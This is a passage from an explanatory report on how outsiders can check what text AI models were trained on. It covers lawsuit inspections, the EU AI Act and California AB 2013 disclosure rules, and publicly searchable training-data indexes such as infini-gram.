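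Searchers with this kind of access can establish more about a closed model than they could from any public index, because they can look for whole documents and read the text around each match. But they still depend on the developer to supply all the relevant files, and confidentiality rules usually keep the results from the public. With a suffix array, the lawyers could check thousands of articles quickly.

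Outside a lawsuit, the developer and the auditor have to agree on an inspector. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues think this is rarely practical. The inspector would need access to trade secrets, a deep understanding of how models are trained and strong security, and often no one meets these conditions and has both sides' trust.

### What the law requires developers to publish

Neither the European Union nor California requires developers to let outsiders search their training data. Both require a public summary.

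The EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what they must publish:

| Type of data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| All text | Its size, in one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, with a link if there is one, and a general description of the others |
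| Data the provider scraped from the web | The names of its crawlers, the dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are publicly known, and otherwise a general description |

A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind that the provider used. Smaller companies have to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The size ranges are so wide that the same range would cover both OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion tokens and an 8-billion-token sample of Dolma.

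A newspaper whose domain is on the list knows that the provider used some content from its site, but not which articles. The list leaves out nine domains out of ten, so the owner of a small blog learns very little from its absence. The European Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from an unlisted site, but this is voluntary.

The EU's AI Office can check whether a provider's summary of its training data is complete, but it will not check whether the provider used a particular work. It can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement began in August 2026, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries.

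If the summary names a public dataset, an auditor can still search an index of that dataset for a passage. A hit there is stronger evidence that the model was trained on the passage than a hit in a similar corpus, though the provider may have filtered the dataset before training.

California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), developers must post a high-level summary of twelve points. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. The law exempts systems for security, aircraft operation and national defence.

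A writer learns almost nothing from a "yes" to the question about copyright, because copyright covers most recent text on the web. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case continues. The judge found that the company had relied on generalisations and hypotheticals (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and the appeals court had not published a decision by November 28. The Knight Institute argues in a brief supporting transparency that a few large companies control what the public can learn about AI systems (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Even if California wins, outsiders will get a description of the training data but no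 way to search the data itself.

### Which indexes can the public search?

Ruckdeschel and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that, to the best of their knowledge, infini-gram's API was the only publicly searchable index of training data on the scale of a large language model. The other services that might count are these:

| Service | Text covered | What a user can search for | Status in late 2026 |
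|---|---|---|---|
| infini-gram's API | OLMo 2's training data, RedPajama and other open corpora | Any string | Running |
| OLMoTrace | Training data of the OLMo models it supports | Only the responses of those models | Running |
| infini-gram mini | Common Crawl and other web text, 83 terabytes indexed in all | Any string | Unclear |
| Data Portraits | The Pile and StarCoder's training data | Passages, best at 99 characters or more | Unclear |

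Infini-gram mini is an exception to the claim if its query service is still running. Its index covers most of OLMo 2's training data and a larger amount of newer web text. But one of infini-gram's builders also worked on infini-gram mini, so the public's ability to search such data would still depend largely on the same few people. OLMoTrace isn't an exception, because users can't type in their own string. Data Portraits isn't one either, because its two corpora are much smaller and it can't return documents.

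The Elasticsearch index of Apertus's training data covers nearly twice as many tokens as OLMo 2's, but it isn't clear whether outsiders can query it. Anyone with enough disk space can download infini-gram's indexes and search them privately. This is safer for personal data, because looking up a phone number through a public service means sending the number to whoever runs it.
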